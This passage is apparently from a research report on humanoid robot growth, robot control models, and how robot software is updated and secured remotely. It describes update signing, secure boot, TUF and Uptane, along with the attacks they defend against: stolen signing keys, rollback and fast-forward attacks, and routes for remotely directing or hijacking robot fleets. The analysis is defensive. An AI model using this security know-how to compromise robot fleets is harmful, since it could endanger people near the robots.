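The other estimate is of how long a robot would take to earn back its cost. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. Forethought assumes that a robot could work three times as many hours and, under expert AI direction, get twice as much done per hour, so its work would be worth $240,000 a year. A $100,000 robot would then pay for itself in five months.

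Forethought adjusts that result upwards. The $100,000 includes only a small share of the factory's cost, because the maker spreads that cost over perhaps ten years of production. Doubling the number of robots every year would require building new factories far faster, and each factory's cost would fall on a single year's output. Building a factory in weeks instead of a year or two would also be very expensive, if it were possible at all. These corrections raise the estimate to one to two years. Forethought then lowers it to a year or less by assuming that half of today's production cost pays for human thinking that AI could do instead.

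| | Output against capital | Time to earn its own cost |
|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | $2.6 trillion a year from $5.4 trillion of capital | $240,000 a year from a $100,000 robot |
| First result | about 2 years | about 5 months |
| After corrections | 1 year or less | 1 year or less |
| What AI must do | Run factories two to four times as productively as people do | Direct robots as well as the best manual workers, at almost no cost |

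The note gives two different final estimates of the doubling time, about a year in the main text and "a few years, rather than months or decades" in the appendix. Forethought calls the work a rough research note and puts less weight on the earnings estimate.

That caution seems right, because the earnings estimate measures how much someone would pay for robots, not how fast factories could build them. If a robot cost $10,000 instead of $100,000, the same calculation would give a payback time of about two weeks, but no factory could double its output that quickly. The earnings estimate also values a robot's work at today's wages, which would probably fall if robots became plentiful. The output estimate is more reliable because it starts from what factories produce. But much of that output is food, medicine and other things that cannot be used to manufacture anything, and switching those factories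 to machinery would take time.

Both estimates also depend on robots that can do essentially all physical work, including mining and repairs. Today's humanoids are nowhere near that. The figures describe how fast growth might be once such robots exist, not when it might begin.

### The business in 2026

AgiBot had revenue of nearly 2 billion yuan ($300 million) in the first half of 2026, compared with 1.05 billion in all of 2025, according to Global Times. In October the company was close to raising 1 to 1.5 billion yuan at a valuation of about 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion), according to TechNode's *Robot maker AGIBOT nears new funding round at RMB 50 billion valuation* (2026). That valuation is around 12 times its annualized first-half revenue, so investors are paying for expected growth. AgiBot also earns money from data and a rental platform, according to 배 (2026), in *[中 하드테크 IPO 빅뱅]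 ⑮애지봇, '3중 수익엔진' 앞세워 퀀텀점프*.

In the first nine months of 2026, Unitree's revenue rose 56% to 1.82 billion yuan, and its net profit rose 271% to 387 million yuan. The profit increase is overstated because the company recorded about 350 million yuan of employee share awards as a cost in the same months of 2025, which lowered that year's profit. In the first quarter of 2026, profit fell 53% while revenue rose 69%, as the company spent more on research and new products, according to Yicai's *Chinese Robot Makers Soar as Unitree Closes In on USD619 Million IPO* (2026).

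Research and education brought in 73.6% of Unitree's humanoid revenue, according to eWeek, which cites the company's prospectus. Noetix sells its Bumi robot to parents and schools, and its founder aims for more than 10,000 sales in 2026. Denain and Rivière think that purchases like these are weak evidence about demand for robots that can do useful work. For that reason, they don't consider the recent doubling of production every six months a reliable guide to later growth.

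Government support makes demand harder to judge. China has committed $138 billion to a state investment fund for robotics, AI and other advanced technologies, according to McKinsey. Direct subsidies to Unitree equalled only about 7% of its pre-tax profit in the first nine months of 2025, but public money can also reach robot makers through the universities and local projects that buy from them. A researcher at the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences told Global Times that the industry relied on demonstration orders and policy-backed pilot projects in its early years and has since moved towards commercial customers.

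Edwards, the chief technology officer of Plus One Robotics, argues that few factory uses justify the cost of a humanoid robot. At several hundred thousand dollars, a robot has to work almost around the clock to pay for itself, and a factory that runs such hours can usually buy specialised machinery that works faster. In parcel sorting, the best humanoid demonstrations reach about 1,000 items an hour, while specialised robots handle 1,300 to nearly 3,000. Plus One sells automation for parcel handling, so Edwards has a commercial reason to favour it, but arithmetic supports the point about hours. Before repairs, a $300,000 robot that lasts three years costs about $50 an hour if it works a single daily shift and about $11 if it runs continuously.

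By the same arithmetic, a $13,000 robot like Astribot's T1 would cost only about $2 an hour on one shift. If such cheap robots can do useful factory work reliably, the objection about price is much weaker, and the remaining doubts are about speed, skill and wear.

Shortages of parts and materials could also slow production. McKinsey describes a deadlock in which suppliers won't build production lines for humanoid parts until orders grow, but orders stay small because parts are expensive. It expects shortages of precision gearboxes, roller screws (which turn a motor's rotation into a straight push) and force sensors. The motors need rare-earth magnets. China does about 69% of the world's rare-earth mining and 90% of its magnet processing, and Elon Musk has said magnet supply affected production of Tesla's humanoid, Optimus.

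China is less dominant in other components. It has about 40% of world capacity for precision bearings and position sensors, and 30% for the electronics that drive motors, according to McKinsey's *China's humanoid robot edge*. Robot makers outside China can buy these from other suppliers, but they may pay more. Roland Berger estimates that trade restrictions add two to three times the normal cost for critical components.

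### Robots bought before their later uses are known

None of the buyers described so far needs a robot that can do everything. A school wants a robot that children can program, and a theme park wants one that can perform. According to TechNode, Noetix built its business on these limited needs by choosing to sell an affordable body first and add more advanced intelligence later. Each sale adds to the number of robots that later software could put to other uses.

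In the Asterisk discussion, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra makes a similar argument. Cotra leans towards thinking that humanoids' "brains" limit their usefulness today more than their bodies do. If AI became good enough to operate the bodies that exist today, many of them might already have been built for ordinary commercial reasons, without anyone planning a general-purpose robot workforce.

The number of robots in use depends on how long they last as well as how many are sold. If output levelled off at 500,000 a year, the most that today's gearbox supply allows, and each robot worked for three years, the number in use would settle at about 1.5 million. If their hands fail within a year and owners do not replace them, far fewer would be able to handle objects. A collapse in sales would shrink the total within a few years, and Recorded Future notes that some observers expect a "hype crash".

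Current purchases also determine what kinds of robots accumulate. A $1,500 humanoid attracts many more buyers than a $45,000 one, but it is a small machine designed for lessons and play. Rapid growth in sales of cheap models could put hundreds of thousands of humanoids into homes and schools while adding few that could do a factory worker's job, no matter what software they ran.

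## How much more existing robots could do with better software

Ajeya Cotra thinks humanoids' brains limit them more than their bodies do. Running different control software on the same robot tests this directly, and the American company Figure did so in September 2026. In homes they had never entered, its humanoids completed 9% of their household tasks with one version of the software and 56% with another. Software is clearly a major limit on tidying and folding. The evidence is much weaker for work that needs skilled fingers or a sense of touch, where the body may be the limit.

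### From camera images to movement

A robot control model is a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. Ai, Amin and colleagues, in *π0.7*, describe one that the American company Physical Intelligence released in April 2026. It works in a repeating cycle:

1. The model receives images from up to four cameras, including a few from the previous seconds, and the current positions of the robot's joints.
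2. A written prompt names the task, such as "clean the kitchen", and the next step, such as "open the fridge door". A person can supply the steps, or a separate planning model can choose them.
3. A network with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) interprets the images and text together. It started as a general-purpose Google model for images and language.
4. A smaller network, with 860 million parameters, uses that interpretation to produce the next 50 movement commands. It starts from random numbers and refines them in five rounds.
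5. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 commands while the model works out the next batch. A simple controller drives each joint towards its commanded position.

Most of the company's robots follow 50 commands a second, so a batch covers one second of movement. The robot uses 0.3 or 0.5 seconds of each batch before switching to a newer one.

The model learns mainly from recordings of robots at work, often with a person steering. Training adjusts the parameters to maximise, approximately, the average of log π(a | o, C), where π is the probability that the model assigns to the recorded movements a, given the camera and joint readings o and the prompt C. A model trained this way copies whatever the recordings contain, including mistakes. Ai and colleagues therefore label recordings with their speed, their mistakes and a quality score from 1 to 5. When the robot is working, the prompt specifies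 quality 5 and no mistakes. Laundry folding kept improving as the researchers added lower-quality recordings with these labels, whereas adding recordings without labels could make it worse. A company can therefore train models on its robots' clumsy and failed attempts, which is an advantage for anyone with a large fleet.

Companies differ on whether to run the model on the robot or in a data centre. Figure's *Helix* describes a humanoid that has two networks on board. One interprets the scene 7 to 9 times a second, and a faster one moves the body. A later version, described in Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, adds a layer for balance and coordination, trained entirely in simulation. The start-up Dream Labs says in *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026) that it runs its model, Dream-1, in a data centre, much as in Isola's scheme, and charges from $3 an hour.

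A robot can control its arms despite a short delay. Physical Intelligence trains π0.7 to handle delays of up to 0.24 seconds, which could be enough time for a nearby data centre to reply. A legged robot has to correct its balance faster than that, so the software that controls balance needs to run on board.

### Unfamiliar homes and tasks

Figure's chief executive, Adcock (2026), announced that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area for its September test. The Chinese outlet 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务* describes the design. The robots had to put away 13 to 15 toys, make a bed, or fold a towel and place it in a basket. Figure had collected no data in the homes, and it used an AI model and human reviewers to check that the toys, towels and bedding were new to the robots. A trial counted as a failure if the robot only partly finished the task or if a person had to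 step in for safety.

In a blind evaluation, the robots succeeded in 237 of 420 trials (56%), according to 爱范儿's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026). A version without pretraining on Index, Figure's collection of recordings of human behaviour, scored 9%. Both versions had the same hardware, network design and task data, so the improvement came from training alone.

The homes and objects were new, but Figure had already trained the robots to do all three tasks in other places. 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) reports that others in the field say the model does not really generalise. The test does not show whether the model can generalise to new tasks, but it does show that a skill learned in one set of homes can work in others without training on site. A maker would need that before it could usefully send the skill to a whole fleet.

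Models do worse on tasks they were not trained on. *Embodied Interpretability* (2026) tested π0.5, a 2025 model from Physical Intelligence, in simulation. The model succeeded in 24% of attempts at unseen tasks. Even on tasks it was trained on, its success rate ranged from 100% for taking meat off a grill to 0% for fitting a ring onto a square peg.

The newer π0.7 can do some short tasks that its makers never collected robot data for, such as scooping rice into a cooker or spinning a desk fan. Ai and colleagues found that it could not cook a sweet potato in an air fryer when simply asked to, but could when a person gave it one instruction at a time. They then trained a planning model on those instructions, and the robot did about as well without the person. They add that the task was not entirely new, because similar appliances had appeared in the model's training data, in videos of people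 and recordings from other laboratories.

In an early air-fryer experiment, a robot's success rate rose from 5% to 95% after about half an hour spent rewording its instructions, according to the researcher Lucy Shi, who spoke to a reporter for an article that appeared in BusinessGhana. The robot and the model stayed the same. Jack Clark saw this kind of capability overhang in GPT-4.

Reliability varies widely between tasks. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review for Epoch AI, covers the evidence as of February, before the π0.7 and 30-home results. The table gives some of its findings.

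| Task | Company | Success rate | Speed compared with a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking mixed items in a warehouse | Amazon | over 99% | about the same |
| Folding napkins | DYNA Robotics | 99.4% | about 60% |
| Sorting parcels | Figure | about 95% | about a quarter |
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | Physical Intelligence | 95% | about a fifth for simple items |
| Folding harder clothes, such as jeans | Physical Intelligence | 75% | a tenth or less |
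| A set of difficult tasks, including unlocking a door | Physical Intelligence | about 52% | about a fifth for the key |

The warehouse figure comes from interviews with roboticists, and several others come from the companies themselves. Robots were most reliable where the surroundings stayed the same and the task was simple. For furniture assembly and cooking, Rivière and Denain found only demonstrations of parts of each job.

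### What people can make the same robots do

If a person can complete a task by teleoperating a robot, the robot's body is good enough for that task, even if a model fails at it. Project Fetch showed this with a robot dog. If the operator also fails, the cause could be either the body or the controls.

Ai and colleagues compared the model π0.7 with human operators at folding shirts using the same robot, a pair of UR5e industrial arms. The ten operators were among the company's most experienced, with an average of 375 hours of practice. Both they and π0.7 had experience with a pair of light arms, but neither had folded shirts with the UR5e arms, which are longer and much heavier. The operators succeeded 80.6% of the time and the model 80%. With credit for partly folded shirts, the operators scored 90.9% and the model 85.6%.

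On this task the model did nearly as well as a person. The arms may be capable of more than 80%, since the operators were making their first attempts and the researchers found these arms harder to steer than the light ones. People would probably do better with practice, and a later model might too.

Operators are also much slower when steering a robot than when using their own hands. In *Failure-Aware Bimanual Teleoperation via Conservative Value Guided Assistance* (2026), people picked up a pen in about 7 seconds by hand and 31 seconds with a robot, and succeeded in all 40 trials both ways. Part of the delay came from the controls, since passing a cup from one robot hand to the other took 60 seconds with the researchers' system and 98 with virtual-reality controls. Teleoperation is therefore a better guide to which tasks a robot can do than to how fast it could do them.

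*SAPS* (2026) blended a person's control of a robot with a model's. In a test with 13 people on a real robot, the combination succeeded significantly more often than either the person or the model alone. The robot's hardware could therefore do more than either controller had achieved with it.

Comparing different models on the same robots also isolates the effect of software. *LM-X* (2026) compared three models, all trained on the same demonstrations, on seven tasks and four real robots, with 20 trials per task. Average success was 36.4% for π0.5, 50.7% for GR00T N1.7 and 73.5% for LM-X, so the choice of model roughly doubled the success rate on the same machines. The researchers were testing their own model against rivals, so the ranking warrants some caution.

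### Touch and hands

In the September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that current training methods cannot give humanoids skilled hands. Machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text partly because engineers already knew how to capture the right data and put it into a suitable form. Speech recognition, for example, relies on sound processing developed for telephone networks. Engineers have no such tradition for touch, and no good way to record what a hand feels, store it and play it back. Figure and Tesla were planning to train their humanoids on videos of people at work, which do not record forces.

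A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin. Brooks describes a Swedish experiment in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long, although she could still see the match and feel with the rest of her hand. Brooks expects the first profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away. His company sells wheeled warehouse robots, so it competes with humanoid makers for some of the same customers and investors.

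If Brooks is right, the overhang in today's humanoids is smaller than their shape suggests, because a software update cannot add touch sensors. For example, Helix 02 uses palm cameras and fingertip sensors that were new in Figure's latest robot, Figure 03, so an update could not have added them to an earlier model.

One reader of the essay objected that Kim Stenger, who was born without a sense of touch, lives independently and holds a job. Brooks replied that Stenger's dexterity is very different from most people's and far from what factory work or nursing requires. Another reader noted that language models learned to write well without experiencing the world their words describe, so robots might learn to use their hands from video alone. But he or she doubted that anyone could collect enough video, and guessed that it would cost trillions of dollars.

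The amount of data now looks like less of an obstacle. Figure says that Index grows by 35 minutes of human experience every second, or about 50,000 hours a day. But more recordings will not answer Brooks's objection if they contain no information about touch.

Two experiments suggest that touch data matters and that researchers can collect it. In *The Missing Touch* (2026), operators steered a robot hand to roll a peg, sometimes with a device that let them feel the contact. The researchers trained one model on each set of recordings. The model trained on recordings made with touch feedback needed 13 attempts to reach 12 successes, and the other needed 19. With so few failures, chance could explain the difference, although the first model was also faster and more consistent. *TouchBridge* (2026) had people demonstrate tasks by hand, with touch recorded, instead of steering a robot. Models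 trained on 60 of these demonstrations per task succeeded 72.5% of the time, compared with 77.5% for models trained on the same number collected by steering a robot. Each successful hand demonstration took only 11.7 seconds on average.

Brooks also cited 15 everyday tasks that a colleague, Benjie Holson, had proposed as a test of human-like dexterity. By February 2026 Physical Intelligence had attempted several of them, including using a key, which Holson had called extremely hard without force sensing. The robots succeeded about half the time, and most tasks needed less than nine hours of training data. These robots were arms with two-finger grippers, so new software had let simple grippers do more than Brooks's essay would suggest.

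The 30-home test is weaker evidence against Brooks, because handling towels and toys takes little sense of touch. Holson had already explained that folding a towel requires only pinching, pulling and a precision of one to three centimetres. Brooks's example of an ordinary human skill is reaching into a bag and finding the right object by feel, and nobody has yet shown a robot with today's hands doing that.

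### Batteries, falls, wear and onboard computers

Battery life limits every kind of mobile robot. Rivière and Denain found that the best four-legged robots run for about two hours and wheeled ones for 10 to 20 hours. A two-hour limit is a serious handicap for a robot meant to replace a worker, but it still leaves more than enough time for a single harmful act.

Better software could make walking humanoids fall less often, but it would not make them lighter, and their falls endanger anyone nearby. Brooks explains that these robots stay upright by putting large amounts of energy into their legs, and when one falls, the legs can swing hard into whatever is near. A robot twice as tall as another of the same shape is about eight times as heavy, and moving it in the same way takes at least eight times the energy. It also has twice as far to fall, so toppling over releases about 16 times as much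 energy. Brooks advises staying three metres away from any full-size walking robot. A reader who appeared to work on Digit, a humanoid made by Agility Robotics, replied that factories can use barriers to keep robots and people apart, and expected to have a version within 24 months that could safely leave its enclosure.

Software also cannot repair worn parts, such as the short-lived hands that Roland Berger described. Figure redesigned the electronics in the forearm and wrist after earlier robots had worked in a car factory, according to the investment research firm Sacra. But software can sometimes compensate for damage. Rivière and Denain describe a control model from the company SkildAI that adapts to jammed motors and missing limbs while the robot is moving.

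The onboard computer may also be too small. At two bytes per parameter, π0.7 needs about 10 gigabytes of memory. An optional second model, which generates images of the robot's next goal, would need about 28 more. The largest language models need far more than either. Smaller control models can work well on narrow tasks. *TurboVLA* (2026) needs less than 1 gigabyte of graphics memory, responds 32 times a second and succeeded in 1,952 of 2,000 trials on a standard simulated test. But it reached that speed on a desktop graphics card that can draw 450 watts, enough to drain a mobile robot's battery quickly.

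An update could give a robot with a weak computer a set of practised skills, but the robot would probably need a network connection for broader understanding. For this reason, some proposals for limiting what a hijacked robot could do would cap its onboard computing power.

### One model in many bodies

An advance in robot control can reach more than one fleet, because recent models can transfer skills between different robot bodies. Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 on robots that had no training data for the task, and found that it sometimes changed its method to suit the new body. For example, the operators who recorded the task of putting a shirt in a bag had used one short arm to hold the bag open and the other to insert the shirt. With a single long arm, the model lifted the shirt in from above. The older π0.5 did much worse when the new body was very different from the one used in the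 recordings.

Recordings from one robot can also help another. When Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) removed data from other types of robot, the model's success at following instructions about unfamiliar objects fell from 94% to 67%. LM-X succeeded 80% of the time on two tasks with a robot that was not in its pretraining data, although it first learned from demonstrations on that robot.

Dream Labs says its model, Dream-1, does not need even those and can control robots it has never encountered, including the PR2, a research robot that first appeared 18 years ago. That would be an extreme case of overhang, because a machine that old would gain new abilities through an internet connection alone. Dream Labs chose which simulated runs to publish, so the published runs show what the model can do but not how often it succeeds.

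All of π0.7's test robots were arms with two-finger grippers, and Dream-1 is for two-armed robots with the same kind of gripper. Legs and jointed fingers are harder to control, and each humanoid design still needs its own controller for balance. A software advance would therefore probably spread first among arms and wheeled robots from many makers.

The UR5e in the shirt-folding test is an ordinary industrial arm, and factories have millions of industrial arms. Ai and colleagues point out that skills could be transferred to such machines from cheap, light arms, on which demonstrations are easier to collect. A factory would still need to add cameras and a suitable gripper, and have a reason to do so. The problem is smaller for humanoids, because AgiBot and Unitree made most of them.

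### Cars and drones

Cars and drones do not need hands, and their bodies already suit their main task, moving. Rivière and Denain give three reasons why software has come further for moving around than for handling objects. A robot can be 10 centimetres off course when it crosses a room and still arrive, but the same error makes it miss a glass it is reaching for. Moving around also does not require managing contact forces, and skills learned in simulation carry over to the real world more reliably. Thousands of driverless trucks already work in mines with little human supervision.

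Makers have used software updates to add abilities to these machines after selling them. In October 2015 Tesla released an update that added automatic steering and lane changing to cars it had been building with the necessary cameras and sensors for about a year. The Chinese drone maker DJI began selling its Mavic 3 in November 2021 and two months later released an update that let it automatically track people and vehicles. In both cases the company had planned the feature and fitted the hardware for it in advance, so the overhang was deliberate.

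Hardware built for future software can still fall short. From 2016 Tesla told buyers that its new cars had all the hardware they would need to drive themselves. In January 2025 Elon Musk conceded that Tesla would have to replace the older computers, at least in cars whose owners had paid for the self-driving software. The steering, brakes and wheels were good enough, but a remote update could not make the computer more powerful.

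## How robot software is replaced remotely

Spot, a four-legged inspection robot from the American company Boston Dynamics, has accepted updates over a network since version 5.0 of its software came out in May 2025, according to The Robot Report's *Orbit 5.0 adds features to Boston Dynamics’ Spot quadruped robot* (2025). Before that, a customer's administrator had to load each new version directly. Boston Dynamics' *Spot and Site Hub Security* (2024) explains in detail how the robot handles an update. It covers version 4.0, but the robot probably checks the file in much the same way however it arrives.

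### One update from start to finish

The maker's engineers first build the new release by turning their source code into programs that the robot's computers can run. Boston Dynamics packs all of a robot's software into one file. A robot usually contains several computers, and software versions that nobody has tested together can cause faults that are hard to trace. In the forum discussion *How are you handling firmware updates on fleet robots without bricking one?*, one participant advised updating a robot's main computer and its smaller controllers "as one unit or not at all".

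The maker then signs the file. It has two linked numbers, a signing key that it keeps secret and a public key that it builds into every robot. A program reduces the file to a short fingerprint, called a hash, which changes if even one character of the file changes. The maker uses the signing key to compute a signature from the hash. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the file, but only someone with the signing key can produce a valid signature for a different file. Boston Dynamics signs each product's releases with a separate key that it uses for nothing else. It also encrypts the releases, which makes them harder for an attacker to study.

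Next, the file goes to a server. Spot's customers use Orbit, Boston Dynamics' fleet management software, which can run in the cloud or on a customer's own server. They can send a bundle of software to any number of robots at once, according to the company's *Spot unlocks more insights about overall site health with new AI-based inspections*. Some makers control this step themselves. Figure says it can send new behaviours and upgrades to its whole fleet of humanoids at once.

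When the file arrives, Spot computes the fingerprint again and uses the public key to check the signature. The robot installs the file only if the signature is valid. It first copies its settings to a separate encrypted part of its storage, and it restarts after the installation. If something interrupts the update, the robot returns to the last release it installed successfully. Without this fallback, a power cut during an update could leave a robot unable to start, and a faulty update to a large fleet could require thousands of visits from technicians.

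### Checking software at start-up

The check before installation does not protect a robot if someone changes its software afterwards. Secure boot therefore checks the software every time the robot starts. On Spot, a small program built into the circuit board runs first and checks the signature on the program that loads the operating system. The core of the operating system then checks everything else as it reads it from storage. If any check fails, the robot does not operate.

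Spot uses a hash tree because checking every file in full each time would be slow. The maker divides the software into blocks and computes a fingerprint for each. It then computes fingerprints of groups of fingerprints until only one is left, and signs that one. The robot can check a single block against the signed fingerprint without reading all the other blocks.

According to Boston Dynamics, an attacker who found a way to change Spot's software temporarily would lose the change at the next restart. The company keeps its secure boot keys in a hardware security module, a device built to use keys without revealing them, and doesn't share them with suppliers. It still has to trust Intel and the maker of the circuit board, which supply the program that runs first.

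The paper also shows why signing keys need more protection than most other secrets. Each Spot has its own key for encrypting stored data, so an attacker who extracts one robot's key cannot read the data on another. But a single release key has to cover every robot of a given type, because the same signed file must work on all of them, so anyone who stole that key could sign software that they would all accept.

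### Old versions and staged release

An old release still has a valid signature, even if it contains a security flaw that the maker has since fixed. An attacker who could get a robot to reinstall it would bring back the flaw. To prevent this, the maker gives each release a version number, and the robot rejects any release numbered lower than the one it has installed. This rule conflicts with the need to return to the old version after a failed update. A common solution is to raise the lowest acceptable number only after the new version has started successfully.

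The Update Framework's *Security* describes "fast-forward" attacks, in which an attacker gives false update records a very high version number so that the maker's later updates look out of date. Attackers can also keep a machine on a flawed version by hiding newer ones from it. A good update system therefore puts an expiry date on its records, so that a machine can detect when it has stopped receiving new ones.

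Makers can limit the damage from honest mistakes by releasing an update to a few machines first. Suppose a maker first sends an update to 200 of its 20,000 robots. If a fault affects one robot in 100, there is an 87% chance that at least one of the 200 will show it (1 − 0.99^200). If it affects one in 1,000, the chance is only 18%, and a full release would then cause about 20 failures. A larger first group would reveal more faults but put more robots at risk. A staged release works only if the fault appears before the next stage begins, so it offers little protection against software designed to misbehave later.

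### Separate keys for separate jobs

If an update system relies on a single signing key, anyone who steals that key can defeat the whole system. The Update Framework (TUF) is an open design that divides signing authority among several keys. Researchers at the University of Washington created it in 2009, according to Muñoz (2025) in *Why the FoundriesFactory platform uses TUF to protect software updates from cyber-threats*. TUF's *Roles and metadata* lists four required roles, each of which signs a different record.

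| Role | What it signs | Where its keys usually are |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of keys to trust for every role, and how many must sign | Offline, in separate secure places |
| Targets | The fingerprints and sizes of the update files | Offline where possible |
| Snapshot | The version numbers of the Targets records, so that nobody can mix old and new ones | Offline where possible |
| Timestamp | The fingerprint of the latest Snapshot record, with a short expiry date | Online, because a computer signs it automatically and often |

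The Timestamp key is the easiest to steal because it is always connected to a network. A thief with only this key can only delay news of updates. To install false software, the thief would also need the Targets key or enough Root keys to replace the Targets key. After a theft, the maker can use the Root keys to make machines reject the stolen key and accept a new one.

A role can also require several signatures. If a maker has five Root keys and requires signatures from any three, it can lose two and still issue a valid list. If a thief has an independent 1% chance of obtaining each key, the chance of obtaining at least three is about 10 × 0.01³, or one in 100,000, compared with one in 100 for a single key. The advantage is smaller if the keys share a weakness, such as the same few employees having access to all of them.

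### Uptane, a version for cars

A modern car contains many small computers from different suppliers, and two cars of the same model may need different software. According to the Linux Foundation's *Secure OTA Updates for Vehicles with Uptane* (2017), carmakers using earlier update systems could automatically choose software for each car on demand only if they kept their signing keys online, where a break-in at the server would expose them. Keeping the keys offline limited the harm from a break-in but prevented carmakers from tailoring updates this way.

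Uptane, a standard that extends The Update Framework to road vehicles, uses two stores of signed information. People control the image repository, which lists all approved software, and they update it fairly rarely with offline keys. An automated system runs the director repository, which uses online keys to tell each car what to install. An update works like this:

1. The car's main computer sends the director a signed list of the software on each of its smaller computers.
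2. The director compares the list with its own records of that car and chooses the updates.
3. It signs instructions that name the software for each computer.
4. The main computer downloads the instructions and the files, and checks that the image repository has approved the same files.
5. Each smaller computer makes its own check before it installs anything.

An attacker who took over only the director could choose from software the carmaker had already approved, but could not add any. The standard also recommends that the image repository list a release number and the compatible hardware for each file. A car can then reject an old or incompatible file even when the director specifies it.

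Carmakers can let suppliers sign the software for the parts they supply, such as a brake controller. The carmaker must then trust more companies, but each supplier's key is valid only for the files the carmaker assigns to it. Uptane also allows a car's smallest computers to check updates only partially, because some lack the memory or processing power for a full check. Computers that make only the partial check are less well protected.

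*zk-ScalHard* (2026) calls Uptane the current industry standard for cars but criticises the amount of data it needs. Each car's report grows in proportion to the number of computers in the car, which increases network traffic and the time needed to check the report. The paper proposes a replacement for Uptane, which is a reason for it to emphasise these drawbacks.

### Which makers report using these designs

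According to Uptane's website, several major carmakers have adopted the standard, which will put it in millions of vehicles. The site names few companies and calls the industry "legendarily secretive". Automotive Grade Linux, a shared operating system for cars, includes Uptane.

Fewer robot makers have said publicly that they use either design. The clearest case is idealworks, a warehouse robot maker that BMW founded in 2020. The company reports in *Secure robotics case study* (Golda and Nassif) that it replaced its own update tools with FoundriesFactory, a commercial platform that sends signed updates to its robots. The case study does not mention The Update Framework, but Muñoz says that the platform fully integrates it. FORT, which supplies products to robot builders, uses the same platform, according to *Real-World IoT Use Cases and Customer Success Stories*. The platform's vendor publishes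 these accounts to attract customers.

*UAV firmware update framework using TUF* (Mukherjee, 2024) reports that the drone company Dronomy planned to add The Update Framework to the software update process of a widely used open-source flight controller, but had not yet done so.

Boston Dynamics describes signed updates and secure boot for Spot but doesn't say whether it uses The Update Framework. Its *Stretch Security* (2025) reports similar protections for its warehouse robot. Figure describes the speed and reach of its update system but doesn't mention keys or signatures. Makers may well have protections that they don't publicise, so these omissions are weak evidence that they lack them. But without this information, customers and regulators cannot tell how many keys an attacker would need to reach most of the world's humanoids.

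Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2025), in *SoK*, scored the security of three humanoids, Pepper, Unitree's G1 EDU and Digit, by matching 39 known kinds of attack with 35 defences. The scores ranged from 39.9% to 79.5%. They cover everything from sensors to conversation, so they do not measure how secure the updates are, but they suggest that security varies a great deal from one humanoid to another.

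### What a signature does not prove

A valid signature shows that someone with the signing key approved a file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the software is safe. For example, Waymo's taxis still passed stopped buses after the company's own school bus update in 2025.

Uptane lists threats that it does not try to stop, including malicious code inside a trusted package and a break-in at the systems where engineers write and build the software. In both cases the maker would itself sign the harmful file, so every later check would succeed. The Update Framework likewise states that trusting a file means assuming that whoever provided it has no "malicious designs".

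Security therefore still depends on trusting the maker, its staff, its suppliers and any government that can compel them to act. Requiring several signatures helps against one dishonest employee, because colleagues must also approve the file. It helps much less if the company's managers order the change, whether by choice or because a government orders them to.

Neural networks make it harder for the people who sign an update to know what they are approving. Figure replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written control code with a 10-million-parameter network that handles balance and movement. Engineers can read code to look for an instruction that should not be there, but nobody can yet check a network's parameters that way. Reviewers therefore have to rely mainly on tests, which cover only the situations someone thought to try.

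### Other remote routes into a robot

A full software update is only one way to change a robot's behavior remotely. The other ways differ in what they change and how the maker protects them, and a signature on the robot's software covers few of them.

| Route | What it changes | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Full software update | Most or all of the robot's programs | Signatures, secure boot and the owner's choice of when to install |
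| New neural-network weights | The robot's learned skills | Signatures, if the maker applies them to weights as well as programs |
| AI model in a data centre | The analysis or movement commands that the robot receives | The security of the model's provider and of the connection |
| Cloud commands | The robot's current task and destination | User accounts, passwords and permissions |
| Teleoperation | Who steers the robot | The operator's login and the owner's approval |
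| Maker's support access | Settings or faults that the maker's staff need to reach | Special credentials and the customer's consent |
| Spoken or written instructions | The task that the robot's AI tries to do | The AI's ability to refuse, and physical or software limits on movement |

A maker can replace a neural network's weights (its parameters) without changing the rest of the software. *SOP* (2026) describes AgiBot's system for doing this continuously. The robots send recordings of their work, including corrections by people, to a central computer that keeps training one shared model. New weights usually reach the robots within seconds or tens of seconds. Each robot waits to switch until it is safe, such as between two attempts at a task.

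AgiBot reports that the system often at least doubled success rates compared with the same training methods alone, and that a model could improve substantially within hours. Staged release is difficult at this speed because a new version may replace the old one before anyone has studied how it behaves.

Some of Spot's abilities can change without any installation. Boston Dynamics hosts the AI models that inspect the robot's photographs and can improve them without updating Orbit, according to Robotics 24/7's *Boston Dynamics releases Spot and Orbit 5.1 update*. The Robot Report adds that these changes require no action from customers. Customers can therefore choose when to install updates, but not when these models change. The models analyse images and do not steer the robot, so the risk is lower than in Isola's proposal, where a remote model would choose the movements.

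**Cloud commands.** Fleet management software assigns tasks to robots and tracks their locations. Boston Dynamics notes that ordinary networks allow "potentially global command and control of a robot fleet". Someone who misused this route could direct the robots, but only to do what their current software allows.

**Teleoperation.** The company 1X uses remote operators to help its home humanoid, NEO, with chores it cannot do alone. Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* reports that staff wearing virtual-reality headsets take control at times the owner has scheduled. Owners can also set areas the robot must not enter and have the system blur people in the images. 1X's chief executive has acknowledged that some risk of a security breach always remains, according to The Jerusalem Post. OODA Loop's *1X NEO household robot set to launch by the end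 of 2026* reports that the company planned to deliver NEO by the end of that year but had not said which chores it would do without help. A person can steer only one robot well at a time, so human operators alone could not direct a large fleet in detail.

**Support access.** Boston Dynamics can log in to a customer's Spot remotely to diagnose problems. The company says it does so only with advance notice and the customer's consent. Its security hardware issues a short-lived credential for a single robot and records which employee received it. Customers can block the connection without affecting the robot's normal operation. These limits make it hard to attack many robots at once through support access, although other makers may be less strict.

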